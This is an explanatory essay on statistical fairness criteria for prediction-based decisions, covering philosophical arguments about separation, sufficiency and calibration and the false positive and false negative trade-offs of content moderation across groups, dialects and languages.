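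Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, developed this into a general principle. The assessor first separates morally decisive factors, such as need or merit, which can justify a difference in benefit or harm, from morally arbitrary ones, such as race, which can't. Fair Equality of Chances then requires the same distribution of benefit or harm in every group at each level of the decisive factor. Truong and colleagues write it as

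F(· | s, d) = F(· | s′, d),

where F is the distribution of benefit or harm, s and s′ are any two groups, and d is a level of the decisive factor.

Loi and colleagues distinguish unjust outcomes from unfair procedures. Removing an innocent post is an unjust outcome, and an imperfect model will always make some mistakes of this kind. The procedure becomes unfair when these mistakes fall more heavily on a group that matters in social life, such as a race or religion. If innocent people born on odd dates lost more posts, the outcomes would be unjust, but the procedure would not be unfair in this sense. Similarly, a lottery for cancer treatment would be a fair procedure that still produced many unjust outcomes.

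Separation follows if the benefit is the decision and the decisive factor is the true outcome. In Loi and colleagues' example, a city gives cash to families to keep children in school, and justice means paying those whose children would otherwise drop out. Children who would drop out should therefore have the same chance of getting the money whatever their race, and so should children who would stay. An uncomfortable result is that if Black children are more likely to drop out, the white children who get money will have needed it less on average than the Black children who do, for the same reason that precision is lower for group B in the moderation example.

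Sufficiency follows if the benefit is the true outcome and the decisive factor is the decision. Loi and colleagues give the example of a company that lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and advises some of them not to race. If drivers who ignore the warning have no claim to safety but drivers cleared to race do, then everyone the company clears should have the same chance of surviving. Loi and colleagues admit that they chose this moral view to fit the criterion. Heidari and colleagues offer a more familiar case, in which the law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, whether or not they crash. On a platform, sufficiency would suit a label that marks links as safe. Users who trust the label should run the same risk of fraud whatever language they speak.

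One objection is that a system can count as unfair under the principle because of a difference that has nothing to do with the group itself. Suppose a grading system judges young students' essays less accurately, and one religious group has more young members. Some philosophers see a bias against the young but not against the religious group. Loi and colleagues reply that the burden still falls on the religious group, and that this matters if the link between age and religion is a lasting feature of society. The same disagreement arises if one group writes more ambiguous posts and so gets less accurate moderation. Anyone who thinks ambiguity justifies the gap has to count it as a decisive factor and defend that choice.

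### Four choices behind every criterion

Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, divide the moral view behind a criterion into four choices:

1. Utility: how much each combination of decision and true outcome benefits or harms the person.
2. Relevant groups: whom to compare. Membership should plausibly be at least a weak cause of the inequality.
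3. Claim differentiator: the feature that gives people different claims to the benefit. This is the decisive factor under another name.
4. Pattern of justice: what a just distribution looks like, such as equality or a guaranteed minimum.

The standard criteria all use equality as the pattern and differ mainly in the utility and the decisive factor. The choices for the two groups above are as follows.

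| What the assessor counts | Decisive factor | Criterion | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing a post | None | Independence | 24% lose it | 17% lose it |
| Losing a post | Whether the post breaks the rules | Separation | 10% of innocent and 80% of rule-breaking posts | The same |
| Losing a post, for innocent authors only | Being innocent | Equal false positive rates | 10% | 10% |
| Whether the post was innocent | The model's decision | Sufficiency | 33.3% of removed posts and 94.7% of those left up | 52.9% and 97.6% |
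| Whether a removed post was innocent | Having been removed | Equal precision | 33.3% | 52.9% |

If the platform's rules are reasonable and its labels accurate, separation fits the harm to authors best, because breaking a reasonable rule weakens a person's claim to keep a post up. If the rule is unjust, such as a ban on a word that a minority uses as a greeting, breaking it doesn't weaken that claim, and independence becomes more plausible. An assessor who treats an author's record of past violations as decisive could use conditional statistical parity, which here means comparing removal rates among authors with similar records.

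Equal overall accuracy has no comparable justification here. The model is right about 88% of A's posts and 89% of B's, but this comparison treats an abusive post left up and an innocent post taken down as the same kind of error. Heidari and colleagues criticise accuracy parity because it doesn't distinguish errors that benefit a person from errors that harm them.

The same error can harm some people more than others. If losing an innocent post harms members of group B twice as much on average as members of group A, perhaps because they have nowhere else to advertise, then equal false positive rates leave B's innocent authors with twice the expected harm. If A's rate is 10%, B's would have to be 5% for the expected harms to match.

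The choice of pattern matters because equality can make everyone worse off, which philosophers call the levelling-down objection. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a cancer drug that cures the disease but can have severe side effects. They score a year with untreated cancer at −0.4, a year after treatment without side effects at 0, and a year with side effects at −0.8. Treatment is therefore worth having only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. Fewer minority patients exceed that threshold because clinical trials included too few people like them.

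To equalise treatment rates, the hospital would have to treat minority patients whose chance of avoiding side effects is below 50%, refuse majority patients whose chance is above 50%, or both. A patient with a 40% chance has an expected result of −0.48 with treatment and −0.4 without it, so the policy would harm some of the people it was meant to help. The alternative patterns avoid this. Under maximin, the hospital picks the policy that gives the worst-off group the best expected result. Under prioritarianism, it maximises total benefit but gives extra weight to that group, and under sufficientarianism, it ensures that every group reaches a minimum.

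### Generative systems

A language model can generate almost any text, often without information about the user, whereas a moderation model makes one of two decisions. Truong and colleagues use Fair Equality of Chances to define what a test of a language model should measure. The designer has to specify the harm or benefit, the arbitrary factors and the decisive factors. For each of these three elements, they find faults in existing metrics for stereotypes in generated text, having examined three: *Marked Personas*, Counterfactual Sentiment Bias and Psycholinguistic Norms.

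The harm is poorly specified because the metrics measure different aspects of stereotyping on different scales. Nobody has explained how to compare the results or how large a difference must be to matter. The sentiment metric also relies on a second model, which may have its own biases.

The designers don't justify their choice of arbitrary factors either. For the sentiment metric, they chose ten countries to compare without explaining why those ten. *Marked Personas* requires the user to name a dominant group, which isn't always possible. Both the sentiment metric and Psycholinguistic Norms treat occupation as arbitrary, like race. In one example for the sentiment metric, a model completes a sentence about a friend who is a baker or an accountant. One completion scores 0.97 and the other 0.17, and the metric counts the gap towards unfairness.

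None of the metrics has a decisive factor that could justify such a gap. Truong's team would leave out words that a group's situation requires, such as medical terms for a condition that mainly affects its members, and would compare sentiment only between nearly identical contexts. This would remove some false alarms, but it also lets designers excuse a real bias by calling the context different. It is therefore essential that designers document each assumption, as the team requests.

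### What the frameworks leave undecided

None of these frameworks determines which factors are decisive. Heidari and colleagues leave that decision to experts and the people affected, and mention the economist John Roemer's proposal that societies make it democratically. Truong and colleagues illustrate how hard this can be with a chatbot that gives paying subscribers better answers. Payment seems like a legitimate reason for the difference, but requiring it excludes poorer users, and income may be an arbitrary factor.

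Recorded outcomes may not reflect what people deserve. Heidari and colleagues warn that using separation means treating everyone with the same label as equally deserving, even though past injustice may have shaped the labels. Analysts can use the frameworks to identify this assumption, but not to test it.

They also do not supply the utilities, which Baumann and colleagues concede are hard to define in practice. Their medical example works because health economists already have a scale for illness. No comparable scale exists for losing a joke, a customer or a funeral notice. If a person's benefit depends on both the decision and the true outcome, Loi and colleagues' principle generally leads to neither separation nor sufficiency, and the assessor needs a custom measure. Loi and colleagues regard the principle as necessary for fairness but not enough on its own, and it always depends on a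 separate theory of which outcomes are just.

Some moral views don't fit a formal fairness criterion. Robert Nozick, for example, judged a distribution by how people acquired what they have, and Baumann and colleagues don't see how to turn that into a formula. Comparing group averages can hide large differences within a group.

Asking the people affected may not produce a single criterion. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants made 128 choices of fairness metrics for features used in credit decisions. Only six chose the same metric, or combination of metrics, for every feature they selected. A platform that consults its users may likewise find that they prefer one standard for race and another for age, and it will still have to decide what to do when the two conflict.

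## What satisfying or violating a criterion proves

Suppose a platform uses equal false positive rates as its fairness criterion and finds that its moderation model removes 10% of group A's posts that break no rules, but 4% of group B's. Many auditors would conclude that the model is unfair, and would have called it fair if the rates had matched. The first conclusion follows only if equal rates are necessary for fairness, meaning that every fair system has them. The second follows only if they are sufficient, meaning that every system with equal rates is fair. (This is unrelated to the criterion called sufficiency.) Philosophers have produced counterexamples to both claims.

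### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven criteria and argues that none of them is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration within groups. One perfectly fair system that breaches a criterion is enough to show that the criterion is not necessary. Since people can dispute the fairness of any real system, Hedden invents one:

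1. Everyone in a population receives a weighted coin at random. A label on each coin gives its true chance of landing heads.
2. Each person then goes, again at random, to room A or room B.
3. An algorithm predicts whose coin will land heads. It reads the label, uses that number as the person's risk score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

No other method can be expected to predict better, and the algorithm ignores which room a person is in. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest. In room A, 9 of the 12 and 1 of the 8 get heads. In room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the other 10 do. The base rate is then 10 out of 20 in both rooms, but everything else differs.

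| What the criterion compares | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct share of "heads" predictions (precision) | 75% | 60% |
| Correct share of "tails" predictions | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
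| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads ÷ actual heads | 1.2 | 1 |

The scores satisfy only calibration, because three quarters of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and likewise for the other scores. The other criteria fail because room A has easier cases. Most of its coins have a probability of heads far from 0.5, while every coin in room B is close to 0.5. For the same reason, a moderation model makes more mistakes about a group that writes more ambiguous posts. The two rooms have equal base rates, so these failures don't come from the unequal base rates used to explain the impossibility results.

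Hedden admits that the example is unrealistic. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and real groups with equal base rates would probably have more similar spreads of risk. But his argument needs only one counterexample. He also offers a variation in which the algorithm makes well-calibrated predictions about real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and borrowers are randomly assigned to the two rooms. Even if past injustice affected their finances, the algorithm does not treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

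His conclusion applies only to predictions, and people can use a fair prediction unfairly. He does not claim that calibration is enough for fairness, and he allows that violating the other criteria may be some evidence of unfairness.

### Whether people are like coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept the example but deny that it applies to most real systems. We can learn a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but we can't release the same defendant a thousand times, so a risk score has to rely on what similar people did. In their view, people have a claim to be treated as individuals, so judging them by other people's conduct is open to a moral objection that doesn't apply to reading a coin's label. A criterion that is unnecessary for the coins might therefore still be necessary for predictions about people.

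Even if judging people by others' conduct is objectionable, Hertweck (2023), in a summary of *People are not coins*, argues that other duties can outweigh the claim to individual treatment, for example when a prediction prevents a greater harm. The prediction then still has to be fair, and group criteria can help ensure that it is.

This reply shows a gap in Hedden's argument but doesn't establish that any criterion is necessary. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, also doubts that the source of the data makes the difference. Suppose a factory makes coins in batches, all coins in a batch have the same bias, and each label records how earlier coins from the batch landed. The algorithm now relies on other people's coins but seems just as fair. Hedden's variation with borrowers raises the same problem, since lenders predict defaults from the records of other borrowers.

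A better defence is that rooms have no importance in social life. The principle of Fair Equality of Chances, for example, covers only socially important groups, such as races or religions, so no arrangement of people in rooms can refute it.

### Whether unequal error rates give anyone a complaint

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, criticizes equal false positive rates more directly. He imagines a course in which every paper truly deserves either an A or a B. Section 1 has 20 true A papers and 10 true B papers, and Section 2 has the reverse. A fallible grader gives 10 Bs in Section 1 and 20 in Section 2, and 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. The grader therefore gives a B to 2 of the 20 students who deserved an A in Section 1 (10%) and to 4 of the 10 in Section 2 (40%).

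Filbert, one of those four, complains that being in Section 2 made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, because the same grader would have applied the same standard to his paper. Long argues that if a higher false positive rate gives nobody a reason to prefer being in another group, nobody has a complaint based on it, so the inequality alone does not make the procedure unfair.

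The grader in these figures is not quite calibrated. Its Bs are equally reliable in both sections, but its As are correct more often in Section 1 (18 of 20) than in Section 2 (6 of 10). Correcting this widens the gap. If both grades were right 80% of the time in both sections, about 7% of the students who deserved an A in Section 1 would get a B, compared with about 47% in Section 2.

Long's other main argument starts from the fact that, when a score is calibrated and base rates differ, equalising false positive rates generally requires a different threshold for each group. If a court used COMPAS scores to give cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest, it would have to set a higher risk threshold for Black defendants than for white ones to equalise the rates. Long concludes that the criterion seems right for detention only because the group with the higher base rate there is also the disadvantaged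 one.

He thinks calibration is different. If a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, a judge who detains everyone with an 8 is applying a harsher standard to Black defendants. They do have a reason to wish the court had treated them as white.

Long's reply to Filbert is weakest where it assumes that the paper stays the same. If the grader gives identical papers the same grade, the error rates for true A students can differ between sections only because good papers in Section 2 look more like B papers. That may be chance in a seminar, but on a platform the cause may be a model that is less accurate on one dialect. A speaker of that dialect whose innocent post is removed has good reason to wish they had written it in another. Long could call this a complaint about needless inaccuracy, which he accepts as legitimate, but an auditor would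 discover that inaccuracy through the gap in false positive rates.

Long himself recognises that the rates can matter indirectly. Unequal rates can be a symptom of miscalibration or of unequal base rates. Needless detentions may also do more damage when concentrated in one community, and outsiders who see a high rate may draw harmful conclusions about the whole group.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, gives such signals more weight. She argues that calibration bears on what to believe about a person with a given score, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. She therefore considers calibration a poor measure of fairness and looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If this ratio differs between groups, the data may be biased, or the algorithm may be compounding an earlier injustice. Hellman regards a difference as a reason for suspicion, not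 as unfairness in itself, so she can accept that nothing is wrong in Hedden's example, where the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B.

Hellman's preferred remedy is greater accuracy, which may require an algorithm to take race into account. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending among white defendants but not among Black ones. She argues that American law forbids such algorithms less often than developers often assume.

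### What a calibrated score means for one person

Hedden and Long both defend calibration by arguing that it makes a score mean the same thing whatever a person's group. Hu (2024) objects in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that everyone belongs to many groups. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows the share of each group with the predicted outcome.

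| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| All | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The score is calibrated by race, age and the two combined, but not by sex. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a score of 8. Her chance of the outcome is 80% based on her race or age, 67.5% based on her sex, and 70% based on all three. Calibration by race doesn't determine which of these figures is right for her.

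Statisticians call this the reference class problem and have no agreed solution. Calibrating the score by sex as well would help, and computer scientists have developed multicalibration methods, which calibrate a score for many overlapping groups at once. But only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every possible group, because for any other predictor someone could define a group of only the people it gets wrong.

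Hu thinks philosophers overlooked the problem because of their examples. The people in Hedden's rooms and Long's sections belong to only one group, so nobody has to ask which group counts. She also questions Hedden's notion of being unfair to someone because of their group. An algorithm combines many features, and no statistic about its output can show that it treated Emily badly because she is a woman rather than because she is 20.

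Hu's argument undermines calibration as a guarantee to individuals, but calibration still has some use as a check on the system. If a model's flags are right 80% of the time for one group's posts and 40% for another's, its developers have a reason to investigate, even though neither figure shows whether a particular flag is right.

### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher collects counterexamples involving race or sex and adds to them. Of the first three below, one is his own and two are from the philosophers Clinton Castro and Benjamin Eva. The last is also Castro's.

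| Case | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A city gives every house the top score for lead paint removal, because missing one could poison a child. Black homeowners' houses contain lead more often | Breaches calibration, since the top score means a higher risk for Black homeowners | Fair |
| A court offers free anger management counselling to defendants at high risk of violence, who are mostly men | Breaches equal false positive rates | Fair |
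| A bank scores borrowers by postcode alone in order to exclude Black applicants. Within each postcode, Black and white borrowers default equally often | Meets calibration | Unfair |
| A court lowers its standard for calling women high-risk until their false positive rate matches men's | Meets equal false positive rates | Unfair |

These verdicts rest on intuition, and some readers will disagree with some of them. A defender of calibration might object that the city's top score is an instruction to treat every house rather than an estimate of risk. But the range of cases makes it hard to believe that any criterion is always necessary or sufficient for fairness. Loi and Heitz (2022) reach a similar view of calibration in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, giving one case in which violating it implies unfairness and one in which it doesn't.

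Fleisher proposes treating the criteria as evidence. Violating a criterion can be a reason to think a system is unfair, and satisfying it can be a reason to think the system is fair. Similarly, a suspect's fingerprints on a murder weapon are evidence of guilt, although a murderer may wear gloves and an innocent person's knife may be stolen. Further facts can defeat either reason, by showing that the result was never good evidence in this setting or by outweighing it.

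The strength of the evidence depends on what the assessor already knows. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how:

odds of unfairness after the test = odds before × P(result | unfair) ÷ P(result | fair).

Suppose an auditor thinks a moderation model is as likely to be unfair as fair, then observes a gap between groups. If 80% of unfair models and 10% of fair ones would show a gap that large, the odds of unfairness rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if the auditor knows that one group writes far more ambiguous posts, so that 80% of fair models would show the gap too, the probability stays at 50%. These numbers are invented, and a real auditor would rarely have precise ones, but should still compare how often unfair and fair models would show the gap.

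Fleisher recommends asking which moral reasons apply and what is known about the causes, then working out what results a fair system would produce. The assessor should write these expectations down before seeing the data. Otherwise, they could explain away almost any gap.

### A violation that counts and one that does not

Fleisher's example of a violation that counts is the use of COMPAS in pretrial detention decisions, where a false positive can lead a court to jail someone needlessly. Fleisher argues that if the justice system worked fairly, harmless Black and white defendants would face roughly the same risk of this. The higher false positive rate for Black defendants is therefore evidence of unfairness, strong enough to outweigh the evidence of fairness from the calibrated scores.

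In the contrasting case, consumers use a credit score to judge whether they can afford a loan. A fair score should give Black and white users equally good information, so the assessor expects it to be calibrated. Miscalibration would therefore be evidence against the score. Unequal false positive rates would not be if repayment rates differ between the groups, because a score that is fair for this purpose should then have them.

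The two cases are statistically alike, however. COMPAS is also roughly calibrated, and rearrest rates also differ between the groups, so its false positive rates were bound to differ. On Fleisher's account, an auditor who already knew this would learn little from the gap about whether the developers built the score fairly. The gap is more persuasive as evidence about the justice system as a whole, including the policing and economic inequality behind the rearrest rates. Fleisher intends this wider reading and rejects attempts to separate an algorithm's own bias from the injustice around it. An auditor who reports such a gap should at least say which system it is evidence about.

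Treating criteria as evidence also explains why forcing a system to meet one can be useless. A developer could equalise the false positive rates of COMPAS by raising the risk scores of white defendants. More white defendants would go to jail, and Black defendants would be no better off. Fleisher calls this news management, because it changes the evidence of unfairness but not the cause. Enforcing a criterion can still help when the violation comes from a fault in the training data and the main harm comes from the algorithm itself.

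Some philosophers hold that each criterion is necessary in its own context. Fleisher counts an earlier version of Fair Equality of Chances among these views. Its proponents require separation for the programme that pays families to keep children in school. Fleisher tests this requirement with a case in which the school also wants to redress past injustice and deliberately favours Black children. The programme then violates separation, but Fleisher considers it fair. A defender could answer that past injustice gives these children a stronger claim and so belongs among the decisive factors. Either way, the assessor has to find out what the programme is for before drawing a conclusion from the violation.

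### Where the unfairness lies

The dispute over COMPAS depends partly on whether an algorithm itself can be unfair, or only the way people use it. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, recommends assessing the prediction and the resulting allocation separately. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024) go further and argue that a prediction model cannot cause unfairness by itself, because unfairness comes from using the model in a particular context. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), a conference handout, argues instead that models are subject to their own standards of justice, for which engineers are responsible.

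In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) argues that fairness is a property of the whole arrangement that makes a decision, including the organisation, its staff, the people it judges and the society around them. On this view, calling an algorithm fair on the basis of its statistics alone is a category error, because it ascribes a property to the wrong kind of thing. He thinks those statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to people. Narayanan co-wrote the textbook that includes *Classification*, and now thinks the field built around statistical criteria has prevented little harm.

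When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black ones, according to a study by Megan Stevenson that Narayanan cites. An audit of the score's error rates could not have revealed the cause, which was how judges responded to the score, not greater bias in the score itself. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, while Black and white defendants within the same county saw similar increases in release.

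Narayanan thinks the narrower question appeals to computer scientists because it lets them set the organisation aside and solve a clean mathematical problem. In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues used the term "framing trap" for the mistake of treating the algorithm as the whole system and leaving out the people and institutions that determine its effects. A developer makes this mistake by equalising the error rates of a bail score without considering the judges who use it.

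Kasy (2024) makes a related argument in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of bias measure departures from what would maximise the decision-maker's profit, and so reflect the decision-maker's interests. He would rather study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups.

### Harms that comparisons miss

A comparison between groups can also miss harm that an organisation does to everyone. Narayanan's main example is software for screening job applicants. Some products have applicants answer set questions on video, and others time how long applicants wait before popping a virtual balloon. Journalists found that one product gave the same video a much higher score after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Bias audits are standard in the industry, but Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its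 tool predicts job performance.

A useless test can pass such an audit. Software that rejects half of all applicants at random rejects half of every group, and half of both the suitable and unsuitable applicants within each group, so it meets both independence and separation. Applicants still lose out on jobs for no reason, and Narayanan adds that having to perform for a machine demeans them.

Another harm of this kind is the lack of an appeal. Governments have used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud, often from faulty data and without letting them contest the accusation. One such system in the Netherlands caused a scandal that brought down the cabinet in 2021. Equal error rates would not have helped people who had no way to correct an error. A platform that removes 10% of every group's innocent posts and hears no appeals also has equal false positive rates. But it treats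 its users worse than a platform that removes 3% from one group and 2% from another and restores most of those posts within a day.

Narayanan would also leave some questions to politics. In 2016, journalists examined the areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery and found that a white resident's chance of living in one was more than double a Black resident's. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for cost and efficiency. Researchers can define fairness to permit a gap of almost any size, but in his view they have no special authority to decide how much a company must do to make up for a country's past.

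Part of this criticism applies less to platforms than to courts. Narayanan names social media moderation as a rare case in which companies leave their staff almost no discretion. When a model removes posts without human review, its false positive rate is the share of innocent posts it removes. How much each removal matters still depends on the poster's circumstances and on whether an appeal succeeds.

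His examples also don't show that comparison is a mistake. He objects that employers use these tools mainly to screen applicants for low-paid work, such as retail and call centres, and rarely to screen the engineers who build them. This is a disparity between groups. Audits miss it because they examine one system at a time, but a wider comparison would find it.

The practical argument for measuring disparities is that they are easy to detect and hard to ignore. Narayanan accepts much of this. Bias is easier to quantify in one centralised system than in thousands of separate human decisions, and outsiders can often measure it without seeing the code. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure with several changes. Amazon abandoned a CV-screening tool that was biased against women, British police altered a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods,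 and Facebook changed how it delivers some advertisements. He calls this pressure for accountability a notable achievement, though he thinks only a few cases ended even partly well.

Narayanan still regards equal error rates as meaningful, provided that people use them to diagnose a wider system and not as a constraint to satisfy. This is close to Fleisher's position and weakens the charge of a category error, because a statistic about an algorithm can be evidence about the institution that uses it. Narayanan doesn't claim to know whether work on disparities delays deeper reform, which he says is hard to test. He has stronger evidence for the narrower claim that vendors have used bias audits as publicity while avoiding checks on whether their products work. A customer can counter this by asking for evidence of validity before comparing results between groups.

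## Content moderation: wrongly removed speech and abuse left standing

A system that removes abuse can take down posts that broke no rule and leave up posts that should have been removed. The first error harms speakers and the second harms targets of abuse, who are often the same people. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) warned that a system might penalise members of a minority for their own speech and also miss the abuse aimed at them. An audit that measures only one kind of error could therefore pass a system that harms the same users through the other.

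A platform might use a model to score every reply for hatefulness and remove those that score above a threshold. Critics could claim that it wrongly removes speech or that it leaves abuse up, and these two claims differ at each step of the assessment.

| | Speakers | Targets of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The model removes an innocent reply | The model leaves a hateful reply up |
| Groups to compare | Groups of authors | Groups that the replies attack |
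| Main harm | Allocative: lost audience or income | Interpersonal: fear, distress, threats |
| Other possible harms | Quality-of-service: the work of rewording posts to get past the model. Representational: the platform treats a dialect as hateful | Allocative: targets leave and lose their audience. Representational: demeaning posts stay in public view |
| Criterion | Equal false positive rates | Equal false negative rates |

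The second row is easy to get wrong. The rates that matter are

FPR(a) = P(removed | innocent, author in group a)

FNR(t) = P(left up | hateful, target in group t).

The usual form of separation groups both error rates by author, so it compares how often the model misses hate written by each group. A model could miss 20% of the hate that each group writes, yet miss 10% of the hate aimed at one group and 40% of the hate aimed at another. An auditor who has data only about the authors can't detect this difference.

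Harm can also be unequal when false negative rates are equal. If the model misses 20% of hateful replies, someone who gets 50 a month sees ten, while someone who gets five sees one.

### Why fewer wrongful removals mean more missed abuse

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, because some innocent replies score higher than some hateful ones. An innocent reply may score high because it quotes an insult to object to it. To reduce both kinds of error, the platform needs a model that is better at telling hateful replies from innocent ones.

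Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, measured both errors for five openly available systems in eleven languages. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety software. Native speakers wrote or checked the test sentences. The harmless sentences resembled hate, for example by negating it or mentioning a minority, while the hateful ones expressed contempt without slurs or swear words.

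The simplest system flagged any sentence that contained a word from a list of offensive terms. In English, it flagged 52.7% of the harmless sentences and missed 60.7% of the hateful ones. When the team restored some very common words it had removed from the list, the system missed 45.7% of the hateful sentences but flagged 70.2% of the harmless ones. A better model reduced both kinds of error. The larger version of Qwen3Guard, a language model that judges whether text is safe, flagged 26.2% of the harmless English sentences and missed 8.6% of the hateful ones, while the smaller version flagged 41.3% and missed 15.0%.

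The gains did not reach every language. The table compares the word list with the larger Qwen3Guard and with PolyGuard, another moderation model.

| | Word list: harmless flagged | Word list: hate missed | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
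| Polish | 13.6% | 85.0% | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0% | 100% | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

All three systems have their lowest false positive rates in Hindi, but an audit of false positives alone would overlook how much Hindi hate they miss. The word list never flags Hindi sentences because its Hindi entries are in another script, and the two models miss more hate in Hindi than in any other language. Arabic speakers fare badly on both kinds of error with PolyGuard, which flagged a larger share of harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

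The sentences were deliberately hard, so these percentages are a poor guide to error rates on ordinary traffic. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were also built mainly to screen requests to chatbots. Chance also produces gaps between languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages, testing it on 100 sentences per language would produce an average gap of 9.2 points between the best and worst languages. The gaps in missed hate are far larger.

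Sabadin and colleagues warn that making a moderation system less sensitive to a dialect, so that it wrongly removes fewer of its speakers' posts, also gives those speakers less protection from abuse. How much protection they lose depends on who writes the abuse. Hindi speakers probably get much of their abuse in Hindi, so a more lenient threshold for Hindi would expose them to more of it. Speakers of a minority dialect may get most of their abuse from outsiders who write in the standard language, and a threshold that is lenient only towards the dialect would leave that abuse as easy to catch as before. An assessor should therefore find out where a group's abuse comes from before assuming that protecting its speech conflicts with protecting it from abuse.

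### Dialect and hate-speech labels

Two studies from 2019 showed that classifiers of the time flagged African American English as abusive more often than other English. Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of tweets that people had labelled for hate or abuse. They then ran the classifiers on tweets by users whose vocabulary was typical of either Black or white neighbourhoods in the United States. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers flagged the Black-aligned tweets more often. One classifier labelled 4.9% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 17.3% as offensive, compared with 1.9% and 6.5% of the white-aligned tweets.

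These figures violate independence, but they would also arise if one set of tweets contained more abuse. To allow for this, Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that contained the same slur or swear word. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed, though many remained. They acknowledged that without true labels for abuse, they could not rule out that a real difference in abuse explained the gaps.

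In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) measured their classifiers' error rates on labelled tweets. One classifier wrongly classified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. It missed more of the hateful or offensive tweets in white-aligned English, classifying 7.9% of them as neither, compared with 1.1% in African American English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, probably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive, so a classifier that nearly always predicted "offensive" would usually match their labels.

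To look for a cause, the team asked online workers to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them a tweet's probable dialect or its author's probable race. Workers without this information said that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.1% for workers who knew the dialect and 30.1% for those prompted to think about race. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the experiment makes the gap in false positives much better evidence of unfairness than the rates alone, because it points to a fault in how the labels were produced.

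Both studies used research classifiers that are now obsolete, and neither tested a platform's own system.

### Why equal removal rates would not settle a complaint

*Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) analysed survey answers from 909 social media users and found that political conservatives, transgender people and Black people reported losing posts or accounts more often than others. It then examined 207 participants' descriptions of the removed content.

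Conservatives' removed posts included misinformation, hate speech, and material that was offensive or that the platform had called offensive. Transgender participants had often lost posts as "adult" content even though the posts followed the site's guidelines. They had also lost posts about transgender and queer issues and posts criticising dominant groups such as men. Black participants had often lost posts about racism and racial justice. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) summarises these removals as true positives for conservatives and false positives for the other two groups. The original study is more cautious and places many of the removals in "gray areas", where neither the rules nor the community's norms give a clear answer.

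Equalising removal rates would not resolve these complaints. Suppose that two groups write 1,000 posts each and lose 100.

| | Group C | Group T |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 100 | 20 |
| Of these, removed | 90 | 18 |
| Innocent posts | 900 | 980 |
| Of these, removed | 10 | 82 |
| Removal rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 8.4% |

The model removes exactly the same share of each group's posts, which satisfies independence, and it catches 90% of each group's violations. But an innocent post by group T is more than seven times as likely to be removed as one by the other group. If innocent posts from both groups were equally likely to be removed, the group that broke the rules more often would lose a larger share of its posts, and its members might reasonably see a pattern in the removals.

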